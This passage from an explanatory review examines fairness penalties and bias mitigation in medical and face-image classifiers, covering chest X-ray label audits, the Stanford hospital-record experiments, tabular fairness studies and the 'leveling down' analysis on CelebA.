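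Equalizing error rates made some loss of calibration unavoidable, because the label is more common in some groups than in others. In MIMIC-CXR, 44.3% of the images of Black patients are labeled "no finding", compared with 34.6% for white patients. If the TPR were 80% and the FPR 20% in both groups, a "no finding" result would be right for 76% of the Black patients who received one and 68% of the white patients. The label applies to 63.4% of images in the youngest age band and 22.9% in the oldest, so with the same error rates the result would be right for 87% of the youngest patients who received one and 54% of the oldest.

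Equalised odds does not always require a loss of AUC. Suppose two groups have the same ROC curve, meaning that whenever their FPRs are equal, their TPRs are equal too. A developer could replace each patient's score with its percentile among the diseased patients of the same group. Both groups would then have the same TPR and FPR at every threshold. The order of patients within each group would stay the same, so each group's AUC would too. Racial groups in chest X-ray data seem to have nearly the same ROC curve. On CheXpert, the DenseNet-121 in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* had an AUC of 0.87 for white patients and 0.88 for both Asian and Black patients.

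So the fall in AUC probably came from the training methods rather than from equalised odds itself. Zhang and colleagues did not test methods that adjust scores or thresholds after training, and they left the theoretical explanation to later work. One likely contributor is that a network can shrink D by making all its scores more alike. If it moves every score halfway towards 0.4, a difference of 0.08 between two groups' means becomes 0.04, and a patient's score of 0.9 becomes 0.65. This damages calibration but does not change the ranking. If the network gives everyone 0.4, the penalty disappears and AUC drops to 0.5. A real network would compress its scores less evenly, so it could lose some of the ranking long before all the scores were equal.

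Choosing race as the attribute also left the penalties little to improve, because under ERM neither AUC nor calibration error differed significantly between Black and white patients. Lotfinia and colleagues report a similar result for AUC, but in MIMIC-CXR their typical test could only detect a gap of about 0.08 or more. They did find significant age gaps in AUC within hospitals, in 64 of 117 models, so age would have been a harder and more informative test of whether a penalty can help a badly served group. Zhang and colleagues describe their results for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR as representative of the other tasks, but for those tasks the appendix repeats only the main comparison, not the results as the penalty increases.

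Later results suggest that the loss need not be large. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports that several correction methods narrowed gaps on in-distribution tests with little loss of AUC, although the fairer models tended to have larger calibration gaps and lower precision. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) introduces a penalty that narrowed differences in error rates while lowering AUC by only 0.006 to 0.007, compared with 0.061 for an older method in the same study. Raising the new penalty's weight further narrowed the gaps and lowered AUC, the same direction as in the X-ray experiment. These are overall AUCs, however, so one group could have gained while another lost.

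### Why the main comparison missed the loss

In the main comparison, the equalised odds methods performed about as well as balanced ERM but did not close the gaps in TPR and FPR. This was because Zhang and colleagues kept the setting with the highest worst-group AUC. AUC fell as λ rose, so this rule picked models with weak penalties, which were close to balanced ERM. The researchers saw the effect of a strong penalty only when they looked at the models the rule had rejected.

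Selecting for the smallest gap would instead have favoured the largest values of λ, and the same methods would have looked very successful to anyone who checked only the gap. Two honest studies could therefore test the same method on the same images, and one could report that it does nothing and the other that it achieves equal error rates. Plotting every group's results across the whole range of λ avoids this problem.

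MEDFAIR may have the same limitation, because its Pareto rule also ends by choosing the highest worst-group AUC. It may therefore have compared several methods with low weights on their fairness terms, which would help explain why the methods' AUC gaps differed so little. It also means that MEDFAIR's results provide little evidence about what happens when a developer requires equal error rates.

### Checking the labels

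All these measurements depend on labels that a program, the CheXpert labeller, assigned in both datasets. It searched the radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease and applied fixed rules to them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already called for careful audits of such labels, and Zhang and colleagues carried one out.

They took 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had labelled "no finding", about 200 from each combination of sex and the three racial and ethnic groups. A board-certified radiologist on the team read each report without seeing the X-ray or any other information about the patient. The label was right for only 64.1% of the reports, and the other 430 or so mentioned something abnormal.

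Label quality did not differ significantly by sex, by race and ethnicity, or between combinations of the two. But with only about 400 reports per racial or ethnic group, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points. Label quality did differ significantly by age, and was best for patients aged 18–40 and worst for those over 80. The classifiers also performed worst for older patients, so bad labels may account for part of that gap. Zhang and colleagues add that older patients often have several conditions at once, which makes their reports harder for both the program and the radiologist to label.

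Labels this poor change the meaning of every accuracy figure. A perfect classifier would call only 64.1% of the "no finding" images clear, because the others are not clear, and its measured TPR would be 64.1%. Its AUC would suffer as well. Suppose it gives every clear X-ray a score of 1 and every other X-ray a score of 0. Let r be the share of "no finding" labels that are right, and let w be the share of images without that label that are in fact clear. Measured against the labels, its AUC would be

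$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + r - w}{2}$$

With r = 0.641 and w = 0, this AUC is 0.82, and any positive w would lower it. The ordinary DenseNet-121, with an AUC of 0.85, would therefore appear to beat a classifier that makes no mistakes. It can do so partly because it learned from the same faulty labels, and so learned which kinds of abnormality the program tends to miss. Its graded scores also help, because it can rank a faint abnormality between a clear X-ray and an obvious disease.

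By the same formula, a gap can appear without any fault in the model. If r were 0.8 for the youngest patients and 0.5 for the oldest (invented figures), the perfect classifier would have an AUC of 0.90 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. Retraining to close that gap could only make the classifier worse. This illustrates the objection by Bernhardt and colleagues that one cannot separate a model's bias from the bias of the dataset used to test it.

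The experiment with rising penalties is less vulnerable to this problem than an age comparison would be, because label quality was similar across racial and ethnic groups. A model's measured AUC can in principle fall while its accuracy improves, if it stops reproducing the program's labeling mistakes. But a penalty on racial differences isn't especially likely to remove mistakes that are about equally common in every racial group, so this is unlikely to explain the large drops in AUC.

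The audit relied on only one reader and checked only reports labelled "no finding", so it gives no estimate of w. Later work supports the result for age. In *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024), three radiologists annotated 692 MIMIC reports and compared four labelling programs with their own readings. Three of the programs, including the CheXpert labeller, made the most errors on reports of patients over 80, with a mean error rate of 15.8%. The CheXpert labeller's overall accuracy of 90.2% is not directly comparable with the 64.1% figure, because it covers 14 labels, most of which are absent from any given report, and counts each label correctly left out as a correct answer.

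Reports can also differ from what the images show. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists check the labels against the X-rays. In MIMIC-CXR, one radiologist agreed with 85% of the "no finding" labels and the other with 80%. They saw only 20 such images, so the true rate behind the 80% could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, a range that includes Zhang and colleagues' estimate. For pneumothorax, another of the benchmark's targets, they agreed with only 30% and 40% of the MIMIC-CXR labels. Some of that disagreement arises because a pneumothorax is hard to see on a frontal X-ray, so the labels may be more accurate than these figures suggest.

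### Comparing the scores with hospital outcomes

Zhang and colleagues also looked for outcomes that do not depend on the labelling program. They linked 42,877 X-rays taken during hospital stays to the patients' records and chose three outcomes they expected to be more common when an X-ray is clear: the patient survived the stay, the stay lasted less than ten days, or the patient left within seven days of the X-ray. They compared these outcomes with the ERM classifier's scores. If a score means the same thing in every group, and the outcome relates to a clear X-ray in the same way in every group, patients with equal scores should do about equally well whatever their group.

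Calibration did not differ significantly between groups when measured against the original automatic labels, but some differences appeared when it was measured against hospital outcomes. Patients in the "other" racial and ethnic category were more likely to die, and more likely to have a long stay, than white or Black patients with the same score. Age groups also differed, especially in length of stay.

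Biased labels could produce such differences, but so could differences in care. The age figures show how hard it is to tell:

| Age | "No finding" label | Survived the stay | Left within seven days of the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 45.5% | 96.6% | 69.8% |
| 40–60 | 36.2% | 94.4% | 68.8% |
| 60–80 | 25.8% | 91.9% | 64.9% |
| Over 80 | 18.5% | 89.8% | 72.5% |

Patients over 80 had the fewest clear X-rays and the most deaths, yet they were the most likely to leave the hospital within a week. Hospitals may discharge many of them to nursing homes, for example, in which case a short stay is weak evidence about their lungs. Survival is better evidence, but people over 80 die more often for many reasons that a chest X-ray does not show.

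## Hospital records: penalising differences between groups

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah at Stanford tried fairness penalties on hospital records before Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to chest X-rays. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), they trained models to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions, and performance fell within nearly every group as the penalty grew. A 2025 study of tabular data (rows and columns) seems to contradict this, because its methods mostly helped one group at the expense of another. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things.

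### Twenty-five prediction problems

Pfohl and colleagues used three American databases. They took one admission for each of 198,644 adults from STARR, which holds Stanford's hospital records. They also used data on 8,074,571 patients from Optum, a database of insurance claims, and on 26,170 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from MIMIC-III.

For STARR and Optum, the models predicted at the start of an admission whether the patient would stay at least seven days and whether they would return within 30 days of discharge. For STARR, they also predicted death in hospital. The four outcomes in MIMIC-III were death in intensive care, death in hospital, and intensive care stays of more than three and more than seven days. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, and race and ethnicity, but the Optum data did not include race and ethnicity. This gives nine combinations of outcome and attribute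 in STARR, four in Optum and twelve in MIMIC-III, for a total of 25.

The models were fairly small neural networks with very many inputs. Each input was a yes-or-no fact about the patient's history, such as a diagnosis, drug order or abnormal laboratory result in a particular period before the prediction. STARR had 539,823 of these, more than two for every patient. The inputs also included the patient's recorded demographics, so a network could treat groups differently if that lowered its loss.

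### The penalised objective

Pfohl and colleagues added a penalty to the average loss that ERM minimises:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \lambda R, \qquad R = \sum_{k} D\big(P(f_\theta \mid A = k),\; P(f_\theta)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the predicted risk for patient i, θ stands for the network's weights, and L is the log loss, the usual measure of error in ERM. D measures how far the distribution of predictions in group k is from the distribution for all patients. If every group has the same distribution, R is zero. As in the X-ray experiment, λ sets the weight of the penalty.

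This version of R penalises departures from demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group, regardless of patients' outcomes. The equal opportunity version compares groups only among patients who had the outcome. The equalised odds version makes that comparison and a separate one among patients who did not. Pfohl and colleagues used six penalties, comparing either means or full distributions for each of the three criteria, like MeanMatch and MMDMatch in the X-ray benchmark. They computed the penalties on the logarithms of the predictions, so a doubling of the mean risk from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 10% to 20%.

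They tried ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10, each about 2.8 times the one before. This gave 1,500 penalised settings across the 25 combinations, and in STARR and MIMIC-III they trained ten models for each setting. They reported results for the whole range of λ, so readers can see the effect of a strong penalty, which a selection rule hid in the main X-ray comparison. But they kept the network settings, such as the learning rate and number of layers, that had worked best for ERM. Retuning them for each penalty might have reduced the losses somewhat.

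### Lower performance within nearly every group

Readmission to Stanford's hospitals shows the starting position. These are the results by race and ethnicity under ERM:

| Group | Patients | Readmission within 30 days | AUC | Average overestimate of risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.21 |
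| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The model ranked Black patients worst, and its predictions were slightly too high for every group.

The penalties usually reduced the differences they targeted. As λ grew, however, AUC and average precision (a measure of how many high-scoring patients really had the outcome) fell within nearly every group, and log loss rose. Shah said in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* that such a fix might make the algorithm "worse for everybody". Pfohl and colleagues plot the changes in performance but do not print the AUCs at high λ. With λ at 10, the equal opportunity penalty on readmission reduced the demographic parity distance, summed over six age groups, from 0.041 to 0.0010. They describe the accompanying fall in AUC and average precision as a "major reduction" for all groups.

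In one of the exceptions, with λ at about 3.6, the AUC for Black patients was 0.69, compared with 0.66 under ERM. That would be a useful gain for the worst-served group, but it rests on very few patients. The test set, a tenth of the data, included about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 returned within 30 days. With so few returns, the standard error of an AUC near 0.66 is roughly 0.045. Comparing two models on the same patients is less noisy, but a difference of 0.03 could still easily be chance. Training ten models for each setting does little to reduce this uncertainty, because they all share one test set.

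Some of the demographic parity penalties also changed performance very little. In principle, they need not affect AUC, since converting scores to percentiles within each group would satisfy demographic parity without changing the ranking.

Equalised odds is much stricter in this form, because matching the full distributions means that the groups must have the same true and false positive rates at every threshold, and therefore the same AUC. If one group starts at 0.66 and another at 0.80, the condition can hold only if the lower AUC rises, the higher one falls, or both. Ranking Black patients more accurately would require information that ERM had not extracted from their records, and a penalty does not add information. However, it is always possible to make the other groups' predictions less informative. This argument applies less well to race in the X-ray data, where the groups already had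 similar AUCs.

A penalty sometimes increased the difference it was meant to reduce. In the STARR readmission models, the equal opportunity distance for sex rose from 0.0056 under ERM to 0.0069 with an equal opportunity penalty at full strength. In the models of hospital death, penalising differences among the patients who died increased a different measure, the demographic parity distance, for all three attributes.

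*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, which also concerns hospital records, describes a known concern that fairness constraints often fail to improve the model for any group and can worsen fit or calibration for all of them. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that their own design may exaggerate how much performance is lost. A method that treats fairness as a fixed constraint, instead of adding a penalty to the loss function, might reach the same equality while reducing performance less. They also compared each group with all patients together. Since white patients make up 54% of the STARR data, the difference between their results and the overall results tends to be small regardless of the model.

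### Calibration and ranking between groups

Pfohl and colleagues found mixed effects on calibration between groups, meaning whether patients with the same predicted risk had the outcome equally often in each group. The effects depended on the database, outcome, attribute and penalty.

This is probably partly because the outcome is more common in some groups than in others. In STARR, 0.6% of patients aged 30–44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75–89. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same average predicted risk. If that average were the overall death rate of 2.1%, it would be 3.5 times the true rate for the younger patients and about half the true rate for the older ones. Readmission rates by race and ethnicity range only from 4.4% to 5.8%, so requiring equal averages would distort those predictions far less.

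Pfohl and colleagues also measured ranking across groups, which matters when a hospital puts all its patients on one list. For each group, they calculated the probability that a patient with the outcome scores above a patient without it from any other group. A model can rank patients well within every group and still do badly on this measure, for example by giving everyone in one group scores that are too low. The measure mostly declined as λ rose, much as AUC did. In some cases the groups' values moved closer together, with at least one rising and others falling.

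### A different result on tabular data

Software engineering researchers have run similar tests on standard tabular datasets. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods and found that they significantly lowered overall performance in 53% of the scenarios. A later study by some of the same researchers looked at performance in each group.

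In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods to 44 tasks, built from five datasets and four types of model. For each of the 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute, they ran every method 20 times on random splits and compared the results with those of the unmodified model. They called a group privileged if it traditionally receives more favourable predictions, such as good credit or a high income.

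The selection rate is the share of people who receive the favourable prediction. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, it fell significantly for the privileged group in 133 and rose in 19. For the unprivileged group, it rose in 164 and fell in 8. True and false positive rates followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, whereas other researchers had found that all groups lost in image and language tasks. With two sensitive attributes at once, the most privileged group again tended to lose and the least privileged to gain.

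Chen and colleagues suggest that methods for tabular data carry over better from training data to new data than methods for images do. In their experiments, the training error averaged 9% and the groups' rates moved in the same directions on training and test data. This may be part of the explanation, but data type cannot be the whole explanation, because hospital records are tabular too. However, STARR's half a million inputs make memorisation a greater risk than in a small table. Only one of the five datasets in the 2025 study is medical. It covers 15,830 people, with a label for high use of healthcare, and supplies four of the 44 tasks.

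### How both results can hold

The 2025 study counted positive decisions in each group. Pfohl and colleagues measured how well the model ranked patients and how accurate its probabilities were. Changing the decision threshold alters the number of positive decisions but doesn't affect the ranking or the probabilities.

The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 patients from one group, 100 of whom will have the outcome. They assume that scores are bell-shaped both for patients with the outcome and for those without it, with equal spread.

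| Model | AUC | Selection rate | Correct positives | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.78 | 24% | 60 | 180 | 78% |
| ERM with a lower threshold | 0.78 | 38% | 75 | 303 | 67% |
| Penalised model | 0.70 | 50% | 75 | 426 | 55% |

Either change benefits this group as measured by selection rate and true positive rate, but the lower threshold does not improve its AUC and the penalised model reduces it. The penalised model produces 123 more false positives while finding the same 75 patients. If the privileged group's selection rate fell at the same time, the result would count as a zero-sum trade-off in the 2025 study, while Pfohl and colleagues would record a loss for every group in which AUC fell.

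A higher selection rate is therefore not the same as better accuracy. Chen and colleagues count more false positives as a possible benefit, because someone who gets a loan without qualifying has still received a favourable decision. In diagnosis, a false positive can mean an unnecessary scan or biopsy, and when the label is "no finding", it is a missed diagnosis.

The 2025 study does not report AUC or log loss for each group, but its average true and false positive rates give some idea of how well the methods separated people who qualified from people who did not. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is zero when people are selected at random, however many are selected. The table shows these rates in percent, averaged over the 32 tasks, for the unmodified models and three of the methods.

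| Method | Privileged: TPR / FPR | Difference | Unprivileged: TPR / FPR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 / 33.4 | 37.0 | 60.5 / 22.9 | 37.6 |
| Reweighting | 64.6 / 29.1 | 35.5 | 66.1 / 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FairSMOTE | 66.9 / 29.9 | 37.0 | 68.7 / 27.9 | 40.8 |
| Equalised odds processing | 66.0 / 32.3 | 33.7 | 63.1 / 28.7 | 34.4 |

FairSMOTE, which adds synthetic training examples and removes labels it identifies as biased, appears to do better than a change of threshold alone. The unprivileged group gained about three points on this difference and the privileged group lost nothing. Equalised odds processing, the method of Hardt and colleagues, raised the unprivileged group's selection rate significantly in 22 tasks and lowered it in none, but both groups lost about three points on the difference. These averages are only a rough substitute for AUC, because they combine very different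 tasks and because a new threshold also changes the difference somewhat.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simple threshold change, leaving the privileged group's predictions alone and adjusting the unprivileged group's threshold until both groups had the same selection rate. Compared with MirrorFair, the strongest of the eight methods, this gave the unprivileged group a higher selection rate in 24 of 32 tasks. Overall accuracy was lower in 24 tasks and higher in none.

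A variant that applies MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group worked better. It left the privileged group's predictions unchanged, and overall accuracy was about the same as with ordinary MirrorFair in 28 tasks. The selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points over the unmodified model, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair. Chen and colleagues regard this as helping one group without making the other worse off. That is reasonable if favourable decisions are plentiful, but a clinic with a fixed number of appointments would have to find places for ten more people in every 1,000 than under ordinary MirrorFair, or turn others away.

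Which measure matters more depends on how a hospital uses the predictions. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* notes that clinical risk scores typically rank patients for preventive treatment, screening or care management, and a fall in AUC directly worsens that ranking. For a yes-or-no decision, the threshold matters as well. Shah gives the example of a standard heart risk calculator that overestimates risk in East Asian patients. Clinicians often leave the calculator unchanged and use a different threshold from the usual 7.5% when prescribing statins to these patients.

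### Smaller losses in later clinical studies

Later work on patient records shows that a gap between groups can be reduced with little loss of overall performance. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* corrected differences in calibration or in false negative rates (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses). In both of its datasets, mean AUC stayed within 0.01 of the baseline. In one of them, however, correcting false negative rates lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, from 0.67 to 0.64. These corrections had narrower targets than the penalties in the Stanford experiment, which could explain the smaller loss. The figures are for all patients together, so they could hide a loss in one group.

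*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) is closer to the Stanford design because it also adds penalties to the training objective. Its best models for predicting kidney failure reduced average unfairness by 85%, while changing accuracy by less than a percentage point and raising sensitivity (the true positive rate) by one point. Accuracy is a poor guide here, however. The baseline's accuracy of 95%, sensitivity of 37% and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) of 97% imply that only about 3% of the patients had kidney failure, so a model that predicted it for nobody would be about 97% accurate. The gain in sensitivity is better evidence that the penalty did no harm, but without AUC we can't tell whether the models ranked patients better.

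*FairSelect* (2026) applied bias mitigation methods one at a time to models that predict stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The loss in performance was also small here, but most of the methods did not improve fairness. AUC fell by 0.011 on average and accuracy by 0.015, while two measures of the gap between subgroups grew by 0.061 and 0.072.

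## Face photographs: fairness constraints in high-capacity networks

Pfohl and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that performance fell in nearly every group as they increased the weight of a fairness penalty, and neither team fully explained why. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found similar losses on photographs of faces and proposed an explanation. A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so a constraint on its training errors has almost nothing to correct. This explains well why such constraints fail to help, but less well why they do harm, and it applies only partly to medicine.

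### Seven methods on CelebA

CelebA is a public collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. A labelling company gave each one 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "eyeglasses" or "smiling". Zietlow and colleagues defined two groups using the "male" label, which records the sex that the annotators perceived. They tested seven existing methods and averaged the results over 13 labels whose quality, according to earlier work, does not depend on sex.

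Four of the methods resemble ones from the medical benchmarks: reweighting, adversarial training, a separate final layer for each group, and a penalty on the difference between the groups' mean scores for positive images. Domain-discriminative training teaches the network sex and label together, then corrects for the link between them at test time. GAN debiasing adds synthetic faces from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images. FairMixup trains on blends of images from the two groups.

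The methods came with different code and networks, so Zietlow and colleagues compared each with ERM in the same set-up. They kept the version of each model that had the highest worst-group accuracy during training. The table shows changes from ERM in percentage points, with the higher-scoring group first. The last column is the equal opportunity gap, the difference between the groups' TPRs.

| Method | Accuracy | TPR | Equal opportunity gap |
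|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −0.31 / −0.46 | −4.88 / +2.65 | 15.20 → 7.67 |
| Domain-discriminative | +0.03 / −0.13 | −2.16 / −2.03 | 15.20 → 15.08 |
| Separate final layers | −0.62 / −0.59 | +3.32 / +8.96 | 15.20 → 9.56 |
| Adversarial | −0.51 / −1.44 | −12.70 / −16.37 | 15.20 → 18.87 |
| GAN debiasing | −0.43 / −0.29 | −3.52 / −0.09 | 12.54 → 9.11 |
| Penalty | −0.04 / −2.28 | −17.77 / −9.00 | 12.54 → 3.77 |
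| FairMixup | −3.43 / −5.08 | −33.04 / −28.65 | 7.97 → 3.58 |

All seven methods lowered accuracy in the worse-served group, and six lowered it in both groups, although some of the changes are too small to be meaningful. Six methods still narrowed the equal opportunity gap. When Zietlow and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell as the gap narrowed.

They conclude that existing methods make every group worse off, and the better-served group most. The higher TPR usually fell further, which fits the second part of that conclusion, but five of the seven methods lowered accuracy more for the worse-served group. Under the penalty, the accuracy gap grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points while the equal opportunity gap shrank from 12.5 to 3.8.

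Accuracy can also make a method look worse than it is. Each of the 13 labels is positive in about 21% of CelebA photographs on average, so a classifier that always predicts "no" is right about 79% of the time. A method that finds more positives can easily lose accuracy through extra false alarms. Separate final layers raised the TPR in both groups and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points in each, a trade-off that a screening clinic might gladly accept.

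*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by moving a shared threshold for each method until both groups had a TPR of at least 90%. Averaged over 26 CelebA labels, overall accuracy was then 79.8% with separate final layers, 77.6% with ERM and 75.2% with adversarial training. At least one method that had seemed harmful did better than ERM once a minimum TPR was set in advance.

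### Noise, bias and variance

The explanation uses a standard method that splits a classifier's error on new images into noise, bias and variance. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, because the same image can receive different labels. The other two are defined by training the same network on, say, 100 different random training sets and having the resulting classifiers vote on one new photograph. Bias (B) is 1 if the majority vote differs from the best possible answer and 0 otherwise. Variance (V) is the share of classifiers that disagree with the majority.

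Suppose there is no noise and the person is wearing glasses. If 90 classifiers say so, the bias is 0, the variance is 0.1 and the expected error is 10%. If only 30 say so, the majority is wrong and the bias is 1. The variance is 0.3, but the dissenters are now right, so it reduces the error to 70%. In general,

$$\text{err}(x) = c_1(x)N(x) + B(x) + c_2(x)V(x)$$

where $c_2$ is 1 if the majority is right and −1 if it is wrong. The factor $c_1$ allows for wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. Averaging each term over a group, with its factor included, gives the gap between groups A and B:

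$$\text{gap} = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) - (N_B + B_B + V_B)|$$

Chen, Johansson and Sontag had already split group gaps this way in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). Zietlow and colleagues added an argument about how the terms change with model size.

A small model, such as a logistic regression on a table with a dozen columns, cannot fit its training data closely. Most of its error comes from noise and bias, which both show up in the training error, so equalising the groups' training errors should roughly equalise their test errors.

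A large image network can reach almost zero training error, even if someone has assigned the labels at random. Zietlow and colleagues set the noise to zero because CelebA has only one label per photograph, which they treat as the truth. They set the bias to zero because the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer for every image. This leaves

$$\text{gap} \approx |V_A - V_B|$$

The penalty from the experiment shows why a training constraint cannot reduce this difference:

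$$R = (\bar{f}_A - \bar{f}_B)^2$$

Here $\bar{f}_A$ is the network's mean score for positive training images in group A. Once the network scores every positive training image close to 1, both groups' means are close to 1, so R is close to 0 whatever its weight. The network may still recognise new images from group B less reliably, but R does not measure that.

Delaney and colleagues demonstrate the problem using records of heart attack patients, which they biased by removing half of the men without complications. A standard fairness method applied to boosted decision trees had 100% accuracy and no equal opportunity gap on its training data, but a gap of 11.8 points on new patients. When they instead used held-out patients to choose a threshold for each sex, the gap on new patients was 2.9 points and accuracy was 87% rather than 89%. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports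 the same pattern in criminal justice records, especially with little training data. Some fairness methods there doubled the difference between training and test fairness compared with ERM.

One step in the argument is unjustified, because a perfect fit to the training images does not guarantee zero bias on new ones. If almost every training set has very few women with grey hair, most of the 100 classifiers may misclassify the same new photograph of such a woman, which is bias by the definition above. The practical conclusion still holds, because the training errors reveal neither bias nor variance of this kind.

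### Why the fairness scores improved anyway

If the penalty had nothing to act on, it should not have cut the equal opportunity gap from 12.5 to 3.8 points. Zietlow and colleagues point out that, since useless classifiers can satisfy equalised odds, a method can improve the score by damaging the classifier. Suppose a share q of its decisions no longer depends on the image, and a fraction p of those are "yes". The TPR in group G becomes

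$$\text{TPR}'_G = (1-q)\,\text{TPR}_G + qp$$

The term qp is the same for both groups, so the gap is multiplied by 1 − q. The same holds for false positive rates. When q is 1, both rates equal p in every group, so equalised odds holds exactly.

A penalty can do damage because R is near zero only once the network fits its training images. Before then, the penalty affects every step, and estimates of R can be very noisy. Zietlow and colleagues trained on batches of 64 photographs. About 4.2% of CelebA faces have grey hair, and 86% of those are male, so roughly two batches in three contain no woman with grey hair. If the network computes R on each batch, as is usual, it often compares means based on one or two faces or has nothing to compare. Delaney and colleagues needed batches of 1,000 to make a similar penalty stable on tabular data. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noisy training steps,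 unsuitable synthetic images and early stopping may have caused the damage, but they did not test which mattered.

However, random damage cannot account for the whole result. Reducing the gap from 12.5 to 3.8 points by random damage alone would require replacing 70% of decisions with "no". The average TPR would then fall from 68% to 20%, and accuracy from 92% to about 83%. The penalised network had the same gap with a TPR of 54% and an accuracy of 91%.

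### Synthetic faces for the worst-served group

If the gap comes mainly from variance, more varied training images of the worst-served group should reduce it. Zietlow and colleagues generated such images with a GAN that can convert a photograph into a list of numbers and back. To make a new face, they took a photograph, chose three others with similar numbers and the same label, picked a random point between the four, and converted it into an image with that label. In the targeted version, the program checked after each training step which group had the lowest accuracy on held-out photographs and added synthetic images of that group.

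They tested this on 32 labels, first with two groups (male and not male) and then with four groups that combined sex with the label. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Groups and training images | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 | ERM | 89.41 | 85.68 | 23.18 |
| | Synthetic, untargeted | 89.58 | 85.91 | 24.65 |
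| | Synthetic, targeted | 89.57 | 85.93 | 25.00 |
| Four groups, 160,000 | ERM | 87.37 | 61.74 | 21.99 |
| | Synthetic, untargeted | 87.27 | 61.84 | 21.91 |
| | Synthetic, targeted | 85.77 | 68.06 | 12.27 |

With two groups, the gain in worst-group accuracy was only a quarter of a point, but accuracy rose for 28 of the 32 labels and fell for two. The equal opportunity gap widened by almost two points. As with SWAD on skin photographs, whether this is an improvement depends on which kind of fairness the developer wants.

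In the four-group test, the worst-group figure is instead the lowest of two true positive rates and two true negative rates, because accuracy among men who have the label, for example, is the TPR for men. Targeted images raised this figure by 6.3 points but added 16 errors per 1,000 photographs overall. Zietlow and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between groups. Untargeted synthetic images changed almost nothing, which suggests that the gain came mostly from giving the worst-served group more weight. A run that targeted the same group with only real photographs would have tested this.

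Changing the decision thresholds can similarly raise worst-group accuracy while lowering overall accuracy. Delaney and colleagues trained their own network on the same 32 labels and set thresholds on held-out photographs. When they aimed for the highest worst-group accuracy, it rose from 61.74 to 78.48 and overall accuracy fell from 90.49 to 86.18. The gain was about four points for each point lost, close to the ratio for the targeted images, although the networks differed. When they aimed for equal opportunity instead, the gap fell from 24.70 to 3.93, but worst-group accuracy dropped to 54.20. Accuracy for the worst-served group can therefore fall even with thresholds set on held-out data if the developer optimises only the gap.

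### How far the argument applies to medical images

Treating the noise as zero is questionable even for CelebA. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label the same 1,000 photographs. The two labelers disagreed on 512 photographs for "high cheekbones", one of the 13 labels in the main comparison, but on only three for "eyeglasses". About 17% of the "gray hair" labels in a sample were wrong. The radiologist's audit of "no finding" reports showed that clinical labels can be worse.

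A large enough network can memorise wrong labels too, so noisy labels do not make a fairness constraint effective during training. But they undermine the claim that the remaining gap between groups is mainly due to variance. Chen, Johansson and Sontag proved that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without more information, unless it has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. A better scan or an additional test might provide that information, but more images of the same kind would not.

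Developers usually cannot measure the noise directly, because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, they do not know the best possible classifier. Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest training on increasingly large samples and fitting a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}_G(n) = \alpha_G n^{-\beta_G} + \delta_G$$

Here n is the number of training cases from group G, and $\delta_G$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the groups differ mainly in the first term, collecting more cases should help. If they differ in $\delta_G$, the developer needs better measurements or a different model. But $\delta_G$ is difficult to estimate from a small dataset.

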